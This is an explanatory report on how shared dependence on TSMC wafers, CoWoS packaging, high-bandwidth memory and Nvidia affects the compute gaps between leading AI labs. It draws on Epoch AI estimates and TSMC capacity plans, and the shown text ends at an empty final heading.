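# How shared dependence on Nvidia, TSMC and high-bandwidth memory limits the compute lead of any one AI lab

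## From silicon wafer to a lab's running cluster

The companies that develop the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's lab, now part of SpaceX), depend on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These chips provide a lab's compute, the computing capacity it can use for research, training models and serving them to customers. The supply of accelerators depends on a small number of firms. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates and packages most of them. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make their specialised memory. Nvidia sells most of the finished chips.

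Because the labs all depend on the same scarce parts, some argue that a shortage slows them all, which should make it hard for any one lab to pull far ahead in compute. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how the chips get from the factory to the lab and who controls them along the way.

Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit measures peak speed, but how much useful work a chip does depends on the task. Chip sellers had delivered roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*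 (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Nvidia accounted for over 13 million of them.

### Making one accelerator

The firms that design accelerators do not manufacture them. Nvidia and AMD design chips to sell to others. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Trainium with support from Marvell and Alchip. All four send their designs to TSMC, which makes the chips from leading-edge wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers process with their newest methods and then cut into chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts TSMC's share of the world's capacity for these wafers at about 90%, with a range of 85% to 95%.

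Nvidia's B200 has two processor dies of about 800 square millimetres each, which TSMC makes with a process from its 5-nanometre family (N5). Epoch AI puts the price of a 12-inch wafer at $17,000. The wafer has room for at most 88 dies of that size, ignoring waste at the round edge. Epoch AI assumes that around 60% of the dies work, so one wafer provides processors for about 25 B200s at best.

Processing the wafer takes months because machines build up the circuits in a long sequence of steps. In 2021, SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Wafer Shipments Pushed Into Q1 2023, 2.5 Years After N5* gave about three months for N5 and considerably longer for the newer 3-nanometre family, N3. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, likewise told investors that N3 production starting in the second half of 2022 would bring in revenue only in the first quarter of 2023. These figures date from the start of N3's life,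 and TSMC may have shortened the process since. After fabrication, testing the wafer and cutting it into dies takes another one to four weeks.

The memory comes from a separate set of factories. A fast processor stands idle if data reaches it too slowly, so high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips and places the stacks right beside the processor. A B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM. According to the market researcher TrendForce, as reported in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*, HBM takes more than two quarters to produce, from the start of the wafer to final packaging. That is one and a half to two months longer than DDR5, an ordinary type of computer memory. The memory makers therefore have to start before TSMC does for both parts to arrive together.

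TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, connects the processor dies and memory stacks by placing them side by side on a thin silicon layer of very fine wiring. Conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks. In all, roughly ten weeks pass between the finished logic wafer leaving TSMC's fabrication line and Nvidia selling the chip, with a range of eight to fourteen.

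Packaging cannot begin until the memory arrives, so a shortage of one part holds up all the others. Suppose that in one quarter Nvidia has processor dies for 100,000 B200s, packaging capacity for 90,000 and memory for 70,000. It can finish only 70,000. Memory is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output, and buying more wafers would not raise output until the memory makers caught up. The binding constraint can change from year to year. According to Epoch AI, it moved from packaging to memory during 2025.

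### Getting it to work in a data center

A lab can't use a finished accelerator until it has been built into a complete machine. Nvidia often sells its chips first to distributors and to the server makers that do this work, according to NVIDIA's *Business*, the opening part of its annual filing for fiscal 2026. One common design puts 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 conventional processors into a single liquid-cooled system. Foxconn and Wistron are to build machines for Nvidia in Texas, according to NVIDIA's *Annual Review* (2026).

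The machines then go to the data center's owner, usually a hyperscaler (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle, the companies that run the most data-center capacity) or a neocloud (a smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips). The owner needs a building with cooling and a large supply of electricity. Nvidia rates a B200 at 1,200 watts, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip ownership estimates that each one requires about 2,080 watts, including its share of the rest of the server and the network.

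CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported in May 2025 that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it. By the end of that year it was installing large batches "within weeks", and Epoch AI models the delay at around five weeks. CoreWeave was counting from when it had access to a working building, which takes much longer to construct. Owners have good reason to time chip deliveries to the building's completion, because at $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU, a warehouse of chips waiting for electricity ties up billions of dollars.

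Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's rented chips go live between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale, with about one quarter as the middle value. This interval covers assembly, shipping and installation. Adding three months for wafer processing and ten weeks from finished wafer to sale gives about eight months from blank wafer to running chip for a design on N5. Using the ends of the ranges, the total could be anywhere from six months to a year. The component figures come from different years and firms, so the total is only a rough guide, but it is unlikely to be as short as a few weeks.

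Buyers place their orders even earlier. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2026, according to company results reported by Fortune (2026). Buyers along the supply chain also sign long-term agreements, which reserve a supplier's output for several years, often with a prepayment or a minimum price. So a lab that raises a large sum today will mostly be bidding for chips that are already in production and may be reserved for someone else.

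The delays also mean that the number of chips sold overstates the number running. If deployment takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then; if it takes two, about 12 million were. Shortages at TSMC or the memory makers limit the flow of new compute, but they don't reduce the stock already running or any lead it gives one lab over another.

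### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Ownership of AI compute is increasingly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of them (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

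The ranking of chip owners doesn't show which labs have the most compute. All the hyperscalers except Meta, which has no cloud division, rent chips to cloud customers. Hyperscalers also use chips for ordinary products such as search and ad selection, and provide them to their own AI labs. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shares the rest with other internal users. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly everything they use.

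| Lab | Main chips | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia GPUs | Amazon and Google; from 2026 also xAI and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | Google TPUs, some Nvidia GPUs | Google, its parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Nvidia GPUs | Meta, its parent company, which also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
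| xAI | Nvidia GPUs | xAI, with outside investors in one of its two main sites |

Before its merger with SpaceX, xAI was the only large stand-alone AI developer that owned most of its compute. It has since begun renting compute to others. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that SpaceX is also renting capacity to Google. Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models compete with its own. Chips counted among one company's assets may therefore be used by a direct rival for its research.

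When supply is scarce and price alone does not settle who gets it, each seller along this route decides how much each buyer gets and when. TSMC allocates wafers and packaging among chip designers, Nvidia allocates finished chips among cloud companies and other buyers, and the cloud companies allocate running machines among labs and other customers. A lab that rents can lose out at any of these stages. A lab that owns its data centers avoids the last stage. A parent company that designs its own chips does not need to buy from Nvidia, but it still needs TSMC.

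The compute a lab "uses" is hard to define precisely. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to some of the labs' models through their own services and run those models on their own machines. Anthropic pays for the capacity behind these sales and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, until 2026, did not pay for it and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's practice, which makes a difference of perhaps 10–25% to its estimates. Counting this capacity seems too generous when comparing research strength, since a lab may be unable to move it from customers to experiments.

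### Why compute matters to a lab

A lab needs compute to test ideas, train models, and run the finished models for users. These uses compete for the same machines. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. A lab's research compute is the portion it spends on experiments and training. If AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, they will need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments. A lab with twice the research compute of its nearest rival could then run more of these AI researchers, test more ideas, and perhaps improve its models faster from that point on. If two labs had nearly equal research compute, neither could count on this advantage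 at the outset. Whether the supply chain keeps labs nearly level therefore matters for more than this year's subscription sales.

### The argument in five premises

The dispute is about the compute ratio, which is one lab's compute divided by a rival's. If a lab with 1.5 million H100e and a lab with 1 million both double, the gap between them grows from 500,000 to a million, but the ratio is still 1.5. The argument is that shared shortages keep such ratios modest among the leading labs. This can be true even if the labs are unequal and total compute keeps growing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection that starts from supply-chain bottlenecks, combines fast growth with modest ratios. It projects that global compute will reach 100 million H100e by December 2027 and that the two or three largest developers will each have a 15–20% share of the world's AI compute.

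The conclusion depends on five premises: the labs share a limit on compute supply (1 and 2), no single lab can take most of the supply within that limit or get past it (3 and 4), and the remaining differences between labs don't grow by themselves (5).

1. **All the leading labs draw on the same scarce inputs.** This would be false if something else, such as electricity or money, were the binding constraint for some labs and not for others.

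2. **Supply cannot grow quickly in response to money.** A buyer who could pay for new factories or production lines and have their output within months would defeat this premise.

3. **The scarce supply is spread over several labs.** It would fail if chipmakers or cloud owners gave one lab most of the new capacity, whether for a higher price, under an earlier contract or because they owned part of it.

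4. **No lab can route around the shortage.** Against this would count a lab that obtained large numbers of good chips from a separate supply chain, or that took over enough of the compute now in other users' hands.

5. **The small differences that remain do not compound.** The premise breaks down if a slightly better-supplied lab can use AI to speed up its own research, and then turn that progress into a still larger lead.

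## What a common supply ceiling does and does not equalize

If the first two premises hold, the labs draw on one limited supply that money cannot enlarge quickly. Three conclusions might be drawn from this. The first is that the shortage makes every lab grow more slowly than it otherwise would. The second is that it keeps the ratios between labs' compute near their present values. The third, and most ambitious, is that it pulls those ratios towards one. The first is easily confused with the other two, but one lab can still pull far ahead of another when both have to wait for chips.

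A ceiling on total supply limits only the combined compute of all buyers. If 16 million H100e are running worldwide, two labs might have 2 million each, or one might have 7 million and the other half a million. Estimating the ratio between labs also requires an account of how sellers divide the supply.

### Two labs and a fixed supply

Suppose lab A has 2 million H100e and lab B has 1 million, a compute ratio of 2. Over the next year, A wants another 4 million and B another 2 million. If supply were plentiful, both labs would triple their compute and the ratio would stay at 2. But suppose chipmakers can deliver only 3 million and, for simplicity, nobody else is buying.

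Under proportional rationing, the seller fills half of each order. A ends the year with 4 million and B with 2 million. Both have doubled instead of tripling, and the ratio hasn't moved. This is roughly the picture behind the idea that a shortage slows all the labs together, but it only works if the labs' orders are in proportion to what they already have. If B asks for 4 million, perhaps because it expects a cut, the same rule gives each lab 1.5 million and the ratio falls to 1.4. (Nvidia's actual method of rationing, which comes later, is less mechanical.)

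Suppose the labs bid against each other, with $90 billion for A and $30 billion for B. At $15,000 per H100e, both could buy everything they wanted, and A would have $30 billion left over. With only 3 million on sale, the price rises to $40,000, at which the two budgets buy the entire supply. A gets 2.25 million, B gets 750,000, and the ratio of their total compute rises to 2.4. The shortage widens the gap because A can use its spare money to outbid B. However, the richer lab may not be the one that starts with more compute. If the budgets were reversed, B could buy the full 2 million it wanted, and the labs would end up with equal compute.

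Earlier contracts can override both rules. If B signed last year for its full 2 million, A gets the remaining million no matter how much it offers. If A signed first for its full 4 million, it gets all 3 million available and ends with five times B's compute.

| How sellers divide the new supply | A at year's end (million H100e) | B at year's end (million H100e) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
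| No shortage | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |
| In proportion to orders | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| By bidding, with A richer | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| By contract, B having signed first | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| By contract, A having signed first | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |

In all four shortage cases, the labs have 6 million between them instead of 9 million, so the ceiling slows them as a group. It doesn't necessarily slow each lab, since B still triples when it signs first, as it would with plentiful supply.

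The new ratio lies between the old ratio and the ratio in which the labs split the new chips. If A has *a* and receives *x*, while B has *b* and receives *y*, then (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *y*) lies between *a*/*b* and *x*/*y*. The ratio therefore stays stable only if sellers divide new chips in about the same proportions as the existing stock, and the labs converge only if the split is more even. The amount of new supply affects only how far the ratio moves, so a severe shortage tends to preserve whatever lead a lab already has, which is a problem for the convergence claim. If A and B split 3 million new H100e evenly, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.4. If they split only 1 million evenly, it falls to about 1.7, and if no chips arrive it stays at 2.

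Good evidence supports the claim about pace. Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that "customer demand exceeds available compute" (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). OpenAI told its investors in April 2026 that compute was "now a product constraint". By September, both labs were looking for data centers of only 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt-scale projects ran late (Uko, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, 2026).

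Contracts seem to largely determine how the supply is divided. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for compute, at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. Reuters, as relayed in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), found that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was either non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity.

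Some contracts are less firm. Either side can end the agreement between Anthropic and SpaceX with 90 days' notice, according to *IPO前的军备竞赛*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A lab can also improve its place in the queue fairly quickly. OpenAI signed for 3 gigawatts (GW) of American capacity within 90 days in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*, though signing for capacity is far from having it in operation.

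Labs bid for whatever compute is not already under contract. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to prospectus figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A lab can evidently have less compute than its main rival and still have plenty of money to bid for more.

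### How far apart the labs are

The best available comparison is Epoch AI's set of estimates for December 2025, which go by who used the chips, not who owned them.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | OpenAI's compute ÷ this lab's, Dec 2024 | The same ratio, Dec 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
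| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Each ratio here is one median divided by another. Epoch AI's methodology gives a slightly different median for xAI, 635,000, which would make the last ratio 2.7.

None of the labs publishes a full count of its chips, so Epoch AI estimates the totals. Its model gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws from those ranges many times, and calculates a total for each draw. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the median and the interval, which runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, come from these totals. Some of the ranges rest on guesswork, so the intervals partly reflect the analysts' judgement.

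The quality of the evidence varies a lot from lab to lab. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI uses this figure to estimate how many chips OpenAI had, based on the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling and the power each one needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate.

Anthropic's figure starts from 1.4 GW, but that number comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how far Anthropic trailed it. Epoch AI gives a range of about 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It also estimates less compute per megawatt for Anthropic, because about half of Anthropic's capacity probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's newest.

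The estimate for Google DeepMind starts with Google's 5 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about 69% of these, or 3.4 million, were running, and that DeepMind could use around 46% of those. The 46% share is the most uncertain step and could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two-thirds. The estimate for Meta is uncertain for the same reason, because Meta doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its AI lab and the systems that recommend posts and ads. xAI's interval is narrow because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Memphis sites.

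These intervals do not establish that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, which is convenient to assume but surely not quite right, the chance that it did is only about 60%. On the same assumption, the chance that DeepMind was ahead of Anthropic is about 80%, and the chance that Anthropic was ahead of Meta's lab is about 70%. The order of the middle three is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

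The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but other evidence suggests that OpenAI had more compute. OpenAI raised about 50% more money than Anthropic in 2025 and spent 2.4 times as much on cloud compute. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind. xAI's whole interval lies below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, so it is fairly certain that xAI was behind those three, though it may not have been behind Meta's lab.

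The ratios changed considerably during 2025, a year of shortage. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to Anthropic's fell from 1.8 to 1.5, while the ratio of OpenAI's to xAI's rose from 1.9 to 2.8. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2024 figure from spending and its 2025 figure from power, so the change of method may explain part of the first shift. Cloud spending alone shows a proportionally smaller fall, from 2.7 to 2.4. The widening gap with xAI is harder to attribute to measurement. The 2025 figures therefore fit poorly with the claim that the ratios stay stable, and no better with the claim that they converge, since the lab with the most compute had about 2.1 times as much as the lab with the least in December 2024 and 2.8 times as much a year later.

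A lead in total compute can also overstate a lead in research compute, because the labs divide their compute differently. Tom's Hardware calculated that training, research and internal use took at least 52% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025, and at least 66% a year later. If Anthropic's share at the end of 2025 was between these figures, it had 0.6 to 0.8 million H100e for research. OpenAI, with its even split, had about 0.9 million. OpenAI would then have had 1.1 to 1.4 times as much research compute as Anthropic, a smaller gap than the one in total compute.

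Epoch AI's estimates stop at December 2025, and later figures are mostly plans. Parekh (2026), drawing on reporting by The Information in the newsletter *AI*, puts Anthropic at 5 GW in 2026 and 9.5 GW in 2027. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each reach 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 was a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. On these figures, the ratio of OpenAI's power to Anthropic's would fall from 1.4 in 2025 to between 1.0 and 1.2 in 2026, then rise to about 1.3 in 2027 if "low double-digit" means 12.

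OpenAI, however, projected in its April memo that Anthropic would have only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, and called its own growth "materially ahead and widening", according to Tangermann's *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. With 12 GW, OpenAI would have 1.5 to 1.7 times Anthropic's capacity. That forecast now looks doubtful because Anthropic has signed many contracts since. Projected ratios can change substantially within months even though the same factories supply both labs.

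SpaceX could change the ratios more than either. Elon Musk has said he is "highly confident" that it can add 10 GW in 2027 to the roughly 3 GW it already has (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*). Analysts cited in the article think this is possible if a great deal goes right. Even if SpaceX succeeds, xAI would not have all of that capacity. By mid-2026 SpaceX's Memphis sites had about 1.4 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.1 million remained for xAI after Anthropic took its share, and Google was due to rent another 280,000 from October.

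### Taking compute from everyone else

The two-lab cases left out all other buyers, which hides the main gap in the simple argument. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). That is about 38% of the world's running compute if the total was 16 million, and about half if it was 12 million. Epoch AI judges that the five labs probably had less than half.

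Much of the remainder goes to recommendation systems at companies such as Meta and Google. Smaller language-model developers use some of it, as do companies running open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Other chips generate images and video or support work in biology and robotics.

As long as these users have most of the compute, a lab can grow faster than total supply by taking over part of their share. A lab with a fraction *s* of the world's compute can outgrow the total by a factor of up to 1/*s*. OpenAI had about 11%, so its limit was a factor of nine. For example, OpenAI could have quadrupled its compute with no new chips, and without taking any from the other four labs, if everyone else had given up a little over half of theirs.

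In practice, the labs would mostly do this by taking a larger share of each year's new chips. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share is therefore multiplied by 4/3 each year, reaching 20% × (4/3)^*t* after *t* years, and doubles in ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. The table extends the example to later years.

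| Year | The two labs' share of all compute | Their share of that year's new chips | Growth in everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | 27% | 30% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 2.6× |
| 3 | 47% | 53% | 2.4× |
| 4 | 63% | 71% | 2.1× |
| 5 | 84% | 95% | 1.3× |

For the first four years, compute outside the labs still more than doubles annually. Nobody has to switch anything off, so the labs can take over a large share of the world's compute without obvious conflict. By the fifth year the labs need nearly all the new chips, and in the sixth they would need more compute than the world has.

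The assumed growth rates are close to those of 2025. OpenAI's compute grew a little over fourfold that year, Anthropic's probably grew faster, and the world total roughly tripled. Epoch AI expected similar rates in 2026, although it warns that too few years of data exist to establish a trend.

Long-term contracts cover much of other users' compute, and Epoch AI expects that it may be very difficult and expensive for the labs to keep raising their share. Recommendation systems support Meta's advertising business, which brings in over $200 billion a year, so Meta would presumably want a high price to give up the chips they run on. Cloud owners with their own AI products have similar reasons to keep capacity for themselves. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).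 Labs will tend to take over the cheapest capacity first, so each further addition should cost more.

### When there is no more room

The labs run out of room to grow sooner if more than two of them are growing this fast. The five labs' combined compute also grew about fourfold in 2025. Starting from their 38% share, and with the world total tripling each year as before, continued fourfold growth would take 57% of all new chips in 2026 and 77% in 2027. In 2028 the labs would need slightly more than the world's entire output of new accelerators, so they could keep up the pace only by taking over machines that others were already using. These dates are rough because the starting share is uncertain and the growth rates could easily change.

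From then on, the ceiling limits the labs much more directly. While they have a minority of the world's compute, they can grow faster than TSMC and the memory makers expand, if they can pay, but once they have nearly all of it, their combined growth can't exceed growth in the total. Epoch AI calculates that for their compute to keep quadrupling, spending on AI chips and data centers would then have to more than double every year, even allowing for cheaper computing. That spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The labs' compute would still grow as new chips arrived, but more slowly, and the pace claim would then be true of them as a group almost by arithmetic.

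How stable the compute ratio between two labs is depends on where their extra chips come from. Suppose lab A has 5 million H100e and lab B has 4 million, a ratio of 1.25. If A takes a million from an advertising business, the ratio rises to 1.5. If it takes the same million from B, the ratio rises to 2, because B shrinks as A grows. So once other users have few chips left to take, each chip that moves between labs changes the ratio more than a chip from another user would. It should also be much harder to get, since the rival lab wants it for the same purpose and may already have it under contract.

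## Wafers and advanced packaging at TSMC

TSMC largely sets how fast the world's supply of chips grows, which affects how soon the labs run out of chips to take from other users. It is therefore a good test of the first two premises, that the leading labs draw on the same scarce inputs and that money cannot quickly enlarge the supply. How well these premises hold differs between wafers and packaging, and has changed since 2024.

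### What CoWoS does

CoWoS, or chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, is named for the order of its steps. In the basic version, TSMC prints fine wiring on a silicon wafer that does no calculation. It attaches the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called interposers, each carrying the chips for one accelerator. TSMC then mounts each interposer, with its chips, on a substrate, a small board that connects the package to the rest of the machine.

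In ordinary packaging, the chips sit directly on the substrate, whose wiring is too coarse for HBM. Each HBM stack exchanges data with the processor over more than a thousand lines at once, and all of them have to fit along a few millimetres of the die's edge. TSMC makes the interposer with chipmaking equipment, so its wiring can be much finer. Ordinary memory would work with ordinary packaging, but it is too slow for these processors.

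Analysts count packaging capacity in interposer wafers per month, which can mislead because the packages are getting larger. Package size is usually measured in reticles, where one reticle is the area a lithography machine can expose in one shot, about 858 square millimetres. 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, reports that TSMC now mass-produces 5.5-reticle packages and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028 that holds up to 20 HBM stacks. By area alone, a 12-inch wafer fits at most 14 of the present packages or five of the larger ones. TSMC could therefore almost triple its output of interposer wafers and package no more accelerators than before, although each one would be much more powerful.

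A failed packaging attempt can also ruin the processor dies and memory already attached. TSMC's yield on 5.5-reticle packages is above 98%, according to 周. A rival process that failed 10% of the time would waste at least five times as many dies and memory stacks, which are also scarce. This gives chip designers a good reason to wait for TSMC even when another firm has spare capacity.

### Why new capacity takes years

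C. C. Wei told analysts on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* that a new fab, or chip factory, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. The building must come first because the tools need a cleanroom, a hall with almost no dust in the air. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) name a lack of cleanroom space as the main reason TSMC cannot simply make more N3 wafers.

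Once the tools are installed, engineers have to find and fix faults until enough of the dies work. This can take a while even for TSMC. The first version of its N3 process had yield problems, and more customers adopted N3 only after TSMC simplified it.

TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget in July from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, according to *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It kept the new figure in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). About 70–80% of the money goes to advanced manufacturing processes, and another 10–20% goes to packaging, testing, mask making and other items together. TSMC also promised a further $100 billion for Arizona in July, but Wei gave no dates for it.

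TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its planned size, but it is doing so for N3. The dates below come from its April call and from NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*, a Taiwanese report on the October call.

| New N3 fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, first new fab | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan |
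| Tainan, further fab announced by October 2026 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

The additional Tainan fab would start production about 15 to 20 months after the October call. That is faster than Wei's two to three years, perhaps because TSMC already had a site or building under way. If the fab takes the usual one to two years to ramp up, it will reach full output in 2029 or 2030. Money committed in 2026 will therefore do little for a lab that needs chips in 2027.

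TSMC can get some extra N3 wafers from its existing fabs sooner than from new ones. It is converting N5 tools to N3, moving some steps between fabs and trying to increase each line's output. N3's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while N5's fell from 36% to 28%. Total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate, N3 revenue rose by about 70% in six months and N5 revenue hardly changed. Higher prices may account for part of the N3 increase, but output evidently rose too. However, the conversions reduce the N5 capacity that AI buyers also need, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, use N5.

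Packaging capacity has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity rose nearly fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive and attributes the figure in its title to market rumour.

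TSMC can also send packaging work to outside firms such as ASE and Amkor, though some outsourcing takes years to set up. For example, the packaging company Xintec agreed in November 2026 to run a line inside a TSMC site, but production will not begin until 2029, according to Qian's *TSMC Rises Nearly 1% Pre-Market*. Still, the second premise is clearly weaker for packaging than for wafers.

### From packaging to wafers, and partly back

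In late 2024 and early 2025, the chip designers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used nearly all of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology. As TSMC expanded that capacity, their combined share fell to roughly 80–85%, and Epoch AI concludes that packaging became less of a bottleneck. Memory then became the main bottleneck.

The same four designers used only about 11% of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. A designer that needed more wafers could try to outbid a phone maker, but almost all the other buyers of CoWoS were AI chip designers too. Packaging therefore limited the total supply of accelerators much more than wafers did, even though TSMC's fabs were also busy.

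The wafer situation changed in 2026, when the main accelerator families moved to N3. Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 replace Blackwell and Trainium2, which both use N5. Google had begun moving in 2025 with the TPUv7. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek already used N3 for phones, and Intel used it for PCs. Nvidia's new Vera processor, which works alongside Rubin, also needs N3, as do several networking chips.

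Chiam and colleagues project that AI will account for just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. In March 2026 they judged that wafer supply had become the main bottleneck and that the packaging shortage was easing.

In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported simultaneous shortages of N3, the newer N2 process and CoWoS. By November, customers were waiting eight months for CoWoS and prices were likely to rise by up to 20%, according to a China Times report cited in Centrum.cz's *TSMC zdraží pouzdření CoWoS o 20 %*.

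Wafers and packaging can both be bottlenecks, although only the scarcer one limits output at any given time. TSMC sizes its CoWoS lines to the number of N3 wafers it expects to make, according to Chiam and colleagues, because packaging capacity without wafers would stand idle. Neither is likely to have much spare capacity, so an unexpected change in one soon causes a shortage of the other. The very rapid growth in N3 revenue between the first and third quarters may be why packaging became tight again. One chip designer may also be waiting for wafers while another has dies waiting for packaging.

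The shortage may well last through 2027. DIGITIMES, a research firm, forecasts that TSMC's customers will want 2.165 million CoWoS wafers that year, or about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. The midpoint of Epoch AI's range for capacity at the end of 2026 is 100,000 wafers a month. If TSMC expanded steadily from there to the rumoured 200,000 by the end of 2027, it would average 150,000 over the year, about a sixth less than demand. DIGITIMES also expects outside packagers to take on work for AMD's and Nvidia's server processors, and demand for these packagers' similar services to grow to 5.5 times its 2026 level.

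### How reliable the estimates are

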